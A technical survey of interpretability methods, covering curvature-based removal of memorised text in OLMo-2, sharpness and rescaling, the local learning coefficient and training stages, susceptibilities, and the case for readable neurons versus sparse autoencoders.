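At most, α explains why one model generalises better than another. It does not describe internal computation, so there is little to test for faithfulness. It predicts how models rank, most reliably when the models are similar. Networks that compute the same function can also have different values of α. If a ReLU layer has two neurons with perpendicular input weight vectors of length 1, its weight matrix has singular values 1 and 1. Rescaling one neuron by a factor of 10, as described earlier, changes them to 10 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Still, α can help an engineer decide which of several similar models to test first when testing is expensive.

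The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer explain how that layer produces one output. Only one symmetric matrix Q gives the correct output for every input, so rescaling the neurons can't change the eigenvectors, which are unique up to sign unless eigenvalues coincide. Such uniqueness is rare among decompositions, but it doesn't guarantee that each eigenvector has a single meaning. Because the full decomposition is exact, researchers could also bound the error of a truncated version, and Pearce and colleagues suggest that this might support safety guarantees.

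The method requires replacing standard layers with bilinear ones. In the reported tests, bilinear layers matched the loss of standard layers for the same training time and did slightly worse for the same amount of data. That is a modest drawback for a developer starting a new model, but the method doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing one.

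## Loss curvature and memorised text in OLMo-2

Language models can recite long passages of their training text word for word. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a four-word prompt. Recitation creates copyright and privacy problems, and it makes a model's abilities harder to explain, because a correct answer could come from a general procedure or from a stored passage.

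In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked directions in a model's weights by how sharply the loss curves along them on real text. They used curvature because a matrix's singular values do not show which directions a model uses for which text. The researchers hoped to find the weights that a model uses for recitation and remove them without harming its other abilities. They mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Its developers published the training data, so the researchers could search it for memorised passages. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, continued with exactly the next 48.

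### Curvature from inputs and gradients

Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature with K-FAC, a method originally developed to speed up training (Martens and Grosse, 2015, *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*).

On one example, let a be the list of inputs to a weight matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight from input i to output k is then gₖaᵢ. Averaging the products of such gradients over many examples gives the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian. K-FAC splits each average into two:

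average(gₖaᵢ · gₗaⱼ) ≈ average(gₖgₗ) × average(aᵢaⱼ)

The averages of aᵢaⱼ form a matrix A, which records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the averages of gₖgₗ form a matrix G, which does the same for the gradients. For a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, A and G together have about 137 million entries, while the Hessian would have almost two quadrillion. Martens and Grosse call the split "a major approximation", since the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. It still captured the coarse structure in a small test network.

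The gradients must be computed on target tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs text but no labels. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens.

The next step is to find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each pair defines a rank-one matrix that reads the input pattern vⱼ and writes the output pattern uᵢ. The weight matrix W is a weighted sum of these pieces:

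W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature mass of a pair is the product λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps pairs in descending order of mass until they make up a chosen share of the total mass, and sets every other Cᵢⱼ to zero.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, A has eigenvalues 8 and 2, and G has eigenvalues 5 and 1. For simplicity, let the eigenvectors point along the coordinate axes, so that each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from G, corresponds to one weight.

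| Weight | Value | Curvature mass |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 3 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 1 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 2 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The masses add up to 60. An edit that keeps 90% of the total retains the three weights with the most mass and deletes the remaining weight, 4, even though it is the largest. The ranking measures how steeply the loss rises per unit of change but ignores how far the edit moves each weight. A standard estimate of the damage, half the mass times the squared weight, is 16 for deleting the weight of 4 and 5 for deleting the weight of 1. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public replication project, proposes ranking weights by mass times squared weight, which would delete the weight of 1 first.

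### Sharp singly, flat on average

Removing low-curvature directions seems the wrong way to remove memorised items. If a model has stored one exact item, a small disturbance should destroy the memory, so the loss on that item should have high curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found this pattern in image classifiers that had fitted every training label, including wrong ones. When 1% of the labels in a standard set of small images were wrong, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about weights, because they measured how the loss curves as the pixels change, not as the weights change.

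Averaging the curvature over many examples resolves the contradiction. If a direction has curvature 100 on one example in 1,000 and none on the rest, its average curvature is 0.1, which is lower than that of a direction with curvature 1 on every example. Different memorised passages rely on different directions, so each direction is sharp for its own passage but flat on average. Directions used by mechanisms that many examples share have higher average curvature, because each of those examples contributes to it.

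K-FAC exaggerates this difference. Suppose the curvature of 100 comes from a squared input of 10 and a squared gradient of 10, both on one example. K-FAC averages them separately, gets 0.01 for each, and multiplies them to get 0.0001 instead of 0.1. The shared direction still gets 1. This helps the edit isolate directions that serve one passage, but it also lowers the ranking of any rarely used mechanism, whether it stores a quotation or computes something useful.

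Merullo and colleagues checked the prediction by comparing how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different input directions. In layer 22, memorised passages activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly. Singular vectors separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but not in a consistent order from the top vectors to the bottom ones.

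Curvature seems better suited to such aggregate comparisons than to judging single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature in image generators tracks how much a whole model memorises, but not how often it copies a particular image.

### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 layers and kept 60% of the curvature mass. In each layer they changed the gate and up projections, the two matrices that feed the MLP's parallel paths. They compared the result with an edit that deletes small singular values and with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to remove.

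One test used memorised training passages that the researchers had held back while tuning the edits. Another asked the model for the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations, none of which had been used in the tuning. The table shows how many the models recited exactly.

| Model | Edit | Training passages | Unseen quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
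| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | Singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

The quotations are the best evidence that memorised passages share something in the weights. BalancedSubnet learned to suppress text like its examples and left most quotations intact, while the K-FAC edit removed most of them without using any. K-FAC still does better if near-verbatim answers count as recitation, with 23.8% of quotations recited after the edit, compared with 79.0% after BalancedSubnet.

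The K-FAC edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 19 corresponds to choosing evenly among 19 tokens. The edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, a substantial loss for a change to three layers.

The edited models also fail differently. When BalancedSubnet blocked a passage, the 7B model often produced "measure measure measure". After the K-FAC edit, it usually wrote fluent text that differed from the original, though it still continued the opening of the United States Constitution correctly. When the researchers altered the positions of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation after the K-FAC edit doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edit had therefore made some of the text harder to elicit without removing it. Merullo and colleagues also warn that further training would probably bring memorised text back, so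 the edit cannot guarantee that a model has forgotten something.

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can choose what a network has to memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a transformer that processes patches of an image, on a dataset in which 10% of the images had random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, although a network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%. The network had evidently learned the correct labels for many of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had been overriding them.

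### From logic to arithmetic

Much of what language models do falls between recitation and reasoning. For example, a model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but can use it in sentences that were not in its training data. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested the edited 7B model on a range of tasks and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept.

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept |
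|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

One word problem shows how the edit damaged arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, while the edited model made its only mistake in the final addition and answered 220. On one set of university-level questions, the edit lowered accuracy in mathematics from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed near 26%.

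The edit reduced the model's recall of rare facts more than its recall of common ones. The edited model could still name most countries' largest cities, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This fits the averaging argument, since fewer training examples would use the weights for a rare fact.

The evidence that logic improved is weaker. Accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but in the example Merullo and colleagues use to illustrate this, the edited model reached the right answer despite wrongly evaluating "False or not True" as true. The division between logic and calculation is also imperfect, because accuracy at counting objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

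### Rarely used or memorised?

Merullo and colleagues explain which weights a kind of behaviour depends on, but not how those weights produce a quotation or a sum. In the 7B model's text results, deleting small singular values did nearly as well as the curvature method, K-FAC, with differences of about two training passages and seven quotations. The methods may have performed similarly because the large singular values lie along the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most, but the researchers did not test this directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1B model's quotations and in the vision transformer, where deleting singular values raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

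The published task results compare K-FAC with BalancedSubnet but not with the singular-value edit, so they don't show whether the ordering from logic to arithmetic is specific to curvature. Other ways of compressing the same matrices might also damage arithmetic first. But not every edit that reduces recitation has this effect. On the set of word problems that includes the sheep problem, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7% with K-FAC and only to 61.0% with BalancedSubnet.

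Calculating the curvature requires no labels, but the researchers chose the layers and the share of curvature mass by checking which settings suppressed passages they knew were memorised. Goodfire hopes that statistics of the text alone could eventually guide these choices. Until then, someone with a model whose training data is secret would first have to find memorised passages by other means.

The model may have memorised some of its arithmetic, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but a general method of addition could suffer the same damage. The network that adds on a clock face uses a few precise directions for every sum. If a language model contained a similar mechanism and sums were rare in its training text, those directions would be unused on most tokens and have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite a study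 that found language models adding by trigonometry. Measuring curvature on text full of arithmetic would help distinguish the two explanations, because a shared mechanism should have high curvature there, while separately memorised sums should still have low curvature.

Two later methods use low-curvature directions without assuming that they store memories. *CrispEdit* (2026) restricts edits to a model's knowledge to these directions to preserve the rest of its behaviour. *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same when teaching a model new tasks or making it forget chosen material, and reports a better balance between the change and what the model retains than competing methods. This supports the more cautious reading that little of the data depends on weights with low average curvature.

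### Exact curvature in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the main effect in small networks in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They calculated the exact Fisher information for each layer, so their results do not depend on K-FAC's split. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise. Keeping only the 45 steepest directions in the first layer left accuracy on ordinary images near its maximum but reduced accuracy on the noise to below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so this kind of edit could not separate them.

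In another experiment, they gave 10% of the ordinary images wrong labels. The separation across the whole network was clear when they calculated the curvature from only the correctly labelled images, but broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. This is a problem for a method that is supposed to work without labels, because excluding the mislabelled images requires knowing which ones they are.

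Bernstein and colleagues also measured which images contributed to each direction's curvature. The results with noise images fit the averaging argument well, because ordinary images contributed most to the steep directions and noise images contributed most to the flat ones. But with wrong labels, correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum. The idea that memorised examples are sharp individually but flat on average therefore explains well how a network stores unusual inputs, but only partly explains how it stores wrong answers to ordinary inputs.

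A similar effect appeared in small transformers that had to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in the prompt. Early in training the transformers could handle new rules, but later they came to rely on the rules they had seen. Removing flat directions from one MLP restored about half of the lost ability, while removing them from attention made performance worse. A simplified model that can be solved exactly suggests when such edits help. Weak but useful features can blend with memorised noise, so removing flat directions loses both. If few labels are wrong, removing nothing is best. The harm to arithmetic in OLMo-2 could be a similar trade-off.

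Bernstein and colleagues caution that the pattern may change qualitatively in larger models. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* provides code for repeating the OLMo-2 1B experiment but lists only the results expected from the original work.

### Rescaling the weights

Researchers had long linked curvature to generalisation by comparing whole networks. In this view, a network generalises better if training ends in a flat minimum, a set of weights surrounded by others with nearly the same loss. Such weights can be rounded with little change in loss, so they need a shorter description, and a network with a short description should overfit less.

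Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that rescaling can make a minimum sharper without changing what the network computes, as in the one-neuron network at the start. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has equivalents as sharp as one likes, provided its Hessian is not zero. Measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not help, because that volume is infinite for every minimum they considered. (The local learning coefficient, which the next section explains, instead measures how fast such a volume shrinks.)

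Correcting sharpness measures for rescaling has not restored support for the older view. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested corrected measures, mostly on transformers, and found that they correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper networks did better on unfamiliar kinds of data. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the size of the weights, because simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other.

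The objection does not directly refute the results of Merullo and colleagues, because they compare directions within one network, but it could still affect which directions count as flat. Kim shows that a SwiGLU layer allows rescaling along the path that includes the up projection. Rescaling the whole projection by one constant, however, multiplies every curvature mass by the same factor, so the shares stay the same and the edit removes the same pieces.

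Rescaling neurons by different factors can change which weights the edit deletes. Suppose the two outputs in the small table above are neurons on the up path. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 preserves the function but makes the neuron's gradient ten times smaller. The curvature masses of its two weights fall from 40 and 10 to 0.4 and 0.1, while the second neuron's stay at 8 and 2. An edit that keeps 90% of the total now deletes both of the first neuron's weights, which it previously kept, so the original and rescaled networks would give different answers after the edit even though their answers were identical before it.

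K-FAC's invariance properties don't remove the problem, because they apply to its training steps and not to the curvatures that the edit ranks. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) explains that these steps have the same effect on a network's function after certain changes of scale. The scale cancels because each step divides the gradient by the curvature.

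The objection is weaker in practice. It does not apply to the gate projections, which make up half of the matrices that Merullo and colleagues edited. Weight decay also discourages extreme scalings because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which in the one-neuron network is about 30 times larger for weights of 20 and 0.3 than for the equivalent 2 and 3. An analyst could also fix the scale before measuring curvature. Kim does this for pairs of matrices to make training more stable, giving both matrices the same overall size without changing the function. Balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in the same way would prevent this kind of rescaling from changing the edit.

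## Stages of training and the local learning coefficient

Second derivatives measure curvature, but they don't always show how the loss behaves around a minimum. For example, the losses w² and w⁴, where w is a single weight, are both lowest at w = 0. The second derivative of w² is 2, but that of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum. The Hessian of w⁴ at that point is therefore the same as that of a loss that doesn't depend on w. A minimum is degenerate if the curvature is zero in some directions, and neural networks have many such directions, partly because of the rescalings described earlier.

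A better measure is the volume of weights whose loss is close to the minimum. For the loss w², the weights with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), and for w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4).

| Tolerated loss ε | Length for w² | Length for 100w² | Length for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

When the tolerated loss falls by a factor of 10,000, the interval shrinks by a factor of 100 for w² and only 10 for w⁴. Its width is proportional to the tolerated loss raised to the power 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and these exponents are the learning coefficients. The loss 100w² has the same coefficient as w², although it is a hundred times steeper.

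Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, extends this idea to any number of weights. Within a small neighbourhood of a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant and m is a whole number that is 1 in simple cases. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, whose LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Each weight with an ordinary quadratic effect adds 1/2 and each unused weight adds nothing, so twice the LLC is a kind of effective parameter count.

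The one-neuron network from the beginning has two weights but an LLC of 1/2, because its loss rises in one direction and stays flat in the other. Rescaling the weights changes how steeply the loss rises but not the LLC, so the LLC avoids the main objection to sharpness measures.

### Fit against complexity

The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability that depends on how well those weights predict the training data. A region of similar weights can receive a large share either because its best weights fit very well or because many of its weights fit nearly as well. Watanabe's formula combines these two effects in the region's free energy:

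F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss at the region's best point. The region with the lowest free energy receives the largest share.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 535 and 745, so the simple solution is preferred. With 10,000 examples, they are about 5,046 and 4,461, so the complex solution is preferred. The preference switches at roughly 3,700 examples. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is preferred. It should also generalise better, because the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/n, as *Math for AI safety* explains.

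*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculates exact values for a network that compresses six features into two dimensions. A solution that represents five features as a pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. Representing all six as a hexagon lowers the loss to 0.048 but fixes three more parameters, which raises the LLC to 8.5. Hoogland and colleagues cite this work as evidence that gradient descent, like Bayesian learning, can jump between such arrangements, and that the estimated LLC changes suddenly when it does.

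### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. The standard estimator, from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), instead measures how much the loss rises when noise disturbs the trained weights:

1. Start from the trained weights w*.
2. Take a small gradient descent step on a random batch of data, pull the weights slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
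3. Repeat this many times and average the loss over all the weights visited.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by a constant t, which sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise.

The estimate is λ̂ = t · (average loss − loss at w*). We can see why this works in simple cases if we ignore the pull in step 2. For the loss w², the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−tw²), so the average loss is 1/(2t) and the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4t) and the estimate is 1/4. For 100w², the sampler stays closer to zero, but the average loss is again 1/(2t).

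The amount of computation is manageable. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 samplers for 200 steps each at every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). For one language model, sampling at all the checkpoints took about 200 hours on a single GPU.

### Dividing training into stages

Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention heads but no MLPs. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was given example inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, from which it had to predict the output for a new input. The researchers smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They looked for changes in the models' behaviour and internal parts during each stage.

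| Model | Training steps | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | +26.4 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | Forms induction heads |
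| Language | 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples, which is zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many layer-normalisation weights fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | Both changes continue, and the collapse spreads to earlier layers |
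| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | +3.6 | Nothing significant found |

An induction head continues repeated text. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then when "D" appears again, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "D" and predicts "urs". It relies on a head in the first layer that records which token came before each position. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit.

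The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five of its training runs, and all five stages of the regression model appeared in every run. Two common summaries of the Hessian, its trace and its largest eigenvalue, revealed only one of the regression model's four stage boundaries. However, two of those boundaries were clearly visible in the ordinary loss.

This method explains when structure forms, but only indirectly what the structure is. The researchers could find the boundaries between stages without knowing the mechanism, whereas the progress measures for modular addition required knowing the key frequencies. But a single number cannot identify an induction head, and very different loss landscapes can have the same LLC, so the researchers had to identify each change with measures designed for it, such as how much a head attends to the previous token. The timing of the changes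 is also approximate. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

The falls in the LLC are harder to explain, since in the theory's standard example the LLC rises as the loss falls. The researchers conjecture that the regression model became simpler when its layer-normalisation weights collapsed, because many other weights then had little effect on the output. They describe their evidence for a link between degeneracy and development as suggestive and leave the question of cause open.

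### Coefficients for single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out which parts of the language model were changing, so they let the sampler move only the weights of one attention head. They called the result a refined LLC. They could also calculate it on a particular kind of data, such as computer code.

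The refined LLC curves of heads with the same function had similar shapes. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets. This fits interpreting the LLC as a measure of complexity. The researchers could not confidently group the heads from their final values alone, so they needed the whole curve.

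The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters more often for this head than for the other. This result is better evidence than a match between curves, because a separate experiment could have refuted the prediction.

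The researchers also used refined coefficients to find a circuit that nobody had described before. Some first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple token sequences midway through training. Further experiments showed that these heads had started to support a bracket-matching head in the second layer. The second-layer head relied on them for nested brackets, but by the end of training it hardly relied on them for unnested ones.

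### Grouping predictions by the weights they depend on

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use the same kind of sampling to study individual predictions. For a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility of an attention head C is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights change, ℓ is the loss on this one prediction, and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over the sampled weights. If changes to an induction head that raise the overall loss raise the loss on the second "Dursley" even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Mathematically, it measures how the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more examples of this prediction.

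Each prediction then has a list of susceptibilities, one per head, and predictions with similar lists depend on the weights in similar ways. Gordon and colleagues calculated 780,000 such lists for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters that they could interpret. One contained words such as "thus" and "therefore", and another contained commas in lists of email addresses. The same symbol could fall into different clusters depending on its role. For example, decimal points and full stops that ended sentences were in separate clusters.

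Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The agreement between two quite different methods suggests that the clusters are real. But the patterns could recur because the models learned from the same kind of text, so the agreement does not show that the models process them by the same mechanism. A cluster shows which predictions the model treats alike, but not how it computes them. Larger searches are under way, and *Math for AI safety* mentions tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with a billion parameters.

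### Choosing data to shape a network

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network, researchers can also work backwards from a desired effect to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as

change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is now a matrix of susceptibilities, and use its pseudoinverse to find the smallest change in the data that should achieve the desired result.

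They first tried this on the three-million-parameter language model. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit and trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights, they formed sooner, and models with a weight of four often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. This is not very surprising, because most of these tokens were repetitions of earlier text, and learning induction does little to lower the training loss if repetitions don't count toward it.

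Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data contained no sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers used the sequences missing from training to test which rule each network had learned.

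Susceptibilities indicated that correctly nested sequences with an extra pair of closing brackets added at the end would raise the LLC of the nesting solution but not of the counting solution. Both rules reject such sequences, so adding them to the training data does not directly favor either rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data and 100 on data enriched with these examples. Average accuracy on the missing sequences was 31% with the original data and 0.4% with the enriched data, meaning that all the networks trained on the enriched data had learned the counting rule.

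A different set of examples was supposed to favour nesting by raising the LLC of the counting solution. Accuracy did rise, to 50%, but not for the predicted reason, since the LLC fell for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the equation, which strictly holds only for tiny changes, may not hold for changes as large as theirs.

### Dependence on the sampler

LLC estimates depend on settings that researchers choose, including the step size, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, and t. Hoogland and colleagues show that bad choices can make the estimate explode, fail to converge or become negative. Estimates made during training are especially questionable, because the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a network that is still training is usually not at one.

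Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, illustrates the problem with a loss that is a straight slope of steepness g. The sampler drifts downhill, and the estimate becomes −t²h²g², where h is the distance within which the pull keeps the sampler. With t = 20 and g = 1, the estimate for the same loss is −4 when h = 0.1 and −16 when h = 0.2. Cai proposes instead measuring how much the loss varies between sampled weights, after subtracting the variation caused by small batches. This method doesn't need a reference loss at w*, but on the straight slope its result still depends on h.

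Proponents reply that the estimates work where they can check them. Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, have known LLCs, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses these networks to choose sampler settings. For networks trained on modular addition, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports estimates within a factor of two of the theoretical value. Wang and colleagues do not guarantee the values for transformers, but they expect the ranking to be right, so that a head with a higher estimate is more complex, and most of their conclusions need only the ranking. But *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) chose its settings by trying many combinations, and leaves a more robust procedure to future work.

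### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian learning. In the free-energy formula, the favored solution changes as the number of examples grows, whereas a network can change during training on a fixed dataset. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) adds that the theory assumes analytic functions, which are smooth in a strong sense, and that networks with non-analytic activation functions would need a separate theory. ReLU is non-analytic because it has a sharp corner at zero.

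*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking in small networks that square their inputs, and derives formulas for the LLC of different solutions. Solutions that generalise have a lower LLC than solutions that memorise, so Bayesian learning gives them more weight. The formulas do not predict when gradient descent will move from memorising to generalising, so the researchers tracked that by experiment.

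Defenders of the theory point out that gradient descent on random batches is noisy and can resemble the sampler described above. Wang and Murfet call this correspondence a hypothesis and count their bracket experiment as evidence for it. The experiment supports the hypothesis because they chose the data using Bayesian quantities and then trained the networks in the ordinary way. But it involved only small networks with two known solutions, and the mistaken prediction about the LLC weakens the evidence.

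### Does the coefficient track circuits?

Barez and colleagues describe the LLC as a successful signature of a model's effective complexity that reveals transitions during training. An independent 2026 test on toy superposition networks was less favourable. A clear jump should occur in these networks when they start to fully use both their internal dimensions, but only about a quarter of 20 training runs showed the expected plateau followed by a jump. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC was higher there than at random points in the same run. But in a setting where the network simply kept two features, without such a transition, the LLC drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. The features also appeared much earlier than the jump that the LLC detected.

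A change in the LLC is therefore not enough on its own to show that a circuit has formed. Hoogland and colleagues had already cautioned that they expect only large changes to produce separate stages, and that someone still has to interpret each change. They also identified stages by plateaus in the LLC curve rather than by its total drift, and checked each stage with other measurements. Researchers could still use the curve to choose which parts of a training run to examine.

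## Are neurons readable, or must features be learned?

The local learning coefficient can show when a network develops new structure, but researchers still have to choose which parts to inspect. Neurons are the obvious choice. Around 2023, however, many researchers concluded that individual neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be readable, and began training second networks to find better units. Several studies from late 2026 argue that most neurons are readable.

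### Why neurons looked unreadable

The best-known evidence against treating individual neurons as readable is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that two unrelated features ended up attached to the same neuron.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes two results from 2023. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to explain neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

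Superposition, which many researchers blamed for polysemantic neurons, is only one possible explanation, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network stores two concepts in two neurons, along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. The network isn't using superposition, though, because it has no more concepts than neurons.

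In the two-concept example, an analyst only has to rotate the coordinates. Under superposition, no rotation is enough because there are more concepts than neurons, so the analyst needs a set of units larger than the set of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn that longer list. It is a small network trained on activations recorded from another network, either in an MLP or in the residual stream. For a vector of activations x, it computes

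f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a list f that is usually many times longer. The second is the decoder, which tries to rebuild x from f. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f is the strength of that direction in x. These directions are the learned features, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimises

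‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in f, so that most entries are zero for any one input. Without this penalty, a list as long as f could reproduce x perfectly and still not separate any concepts. Raising λ leaves fewer active features and makes the reconstruction worse. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

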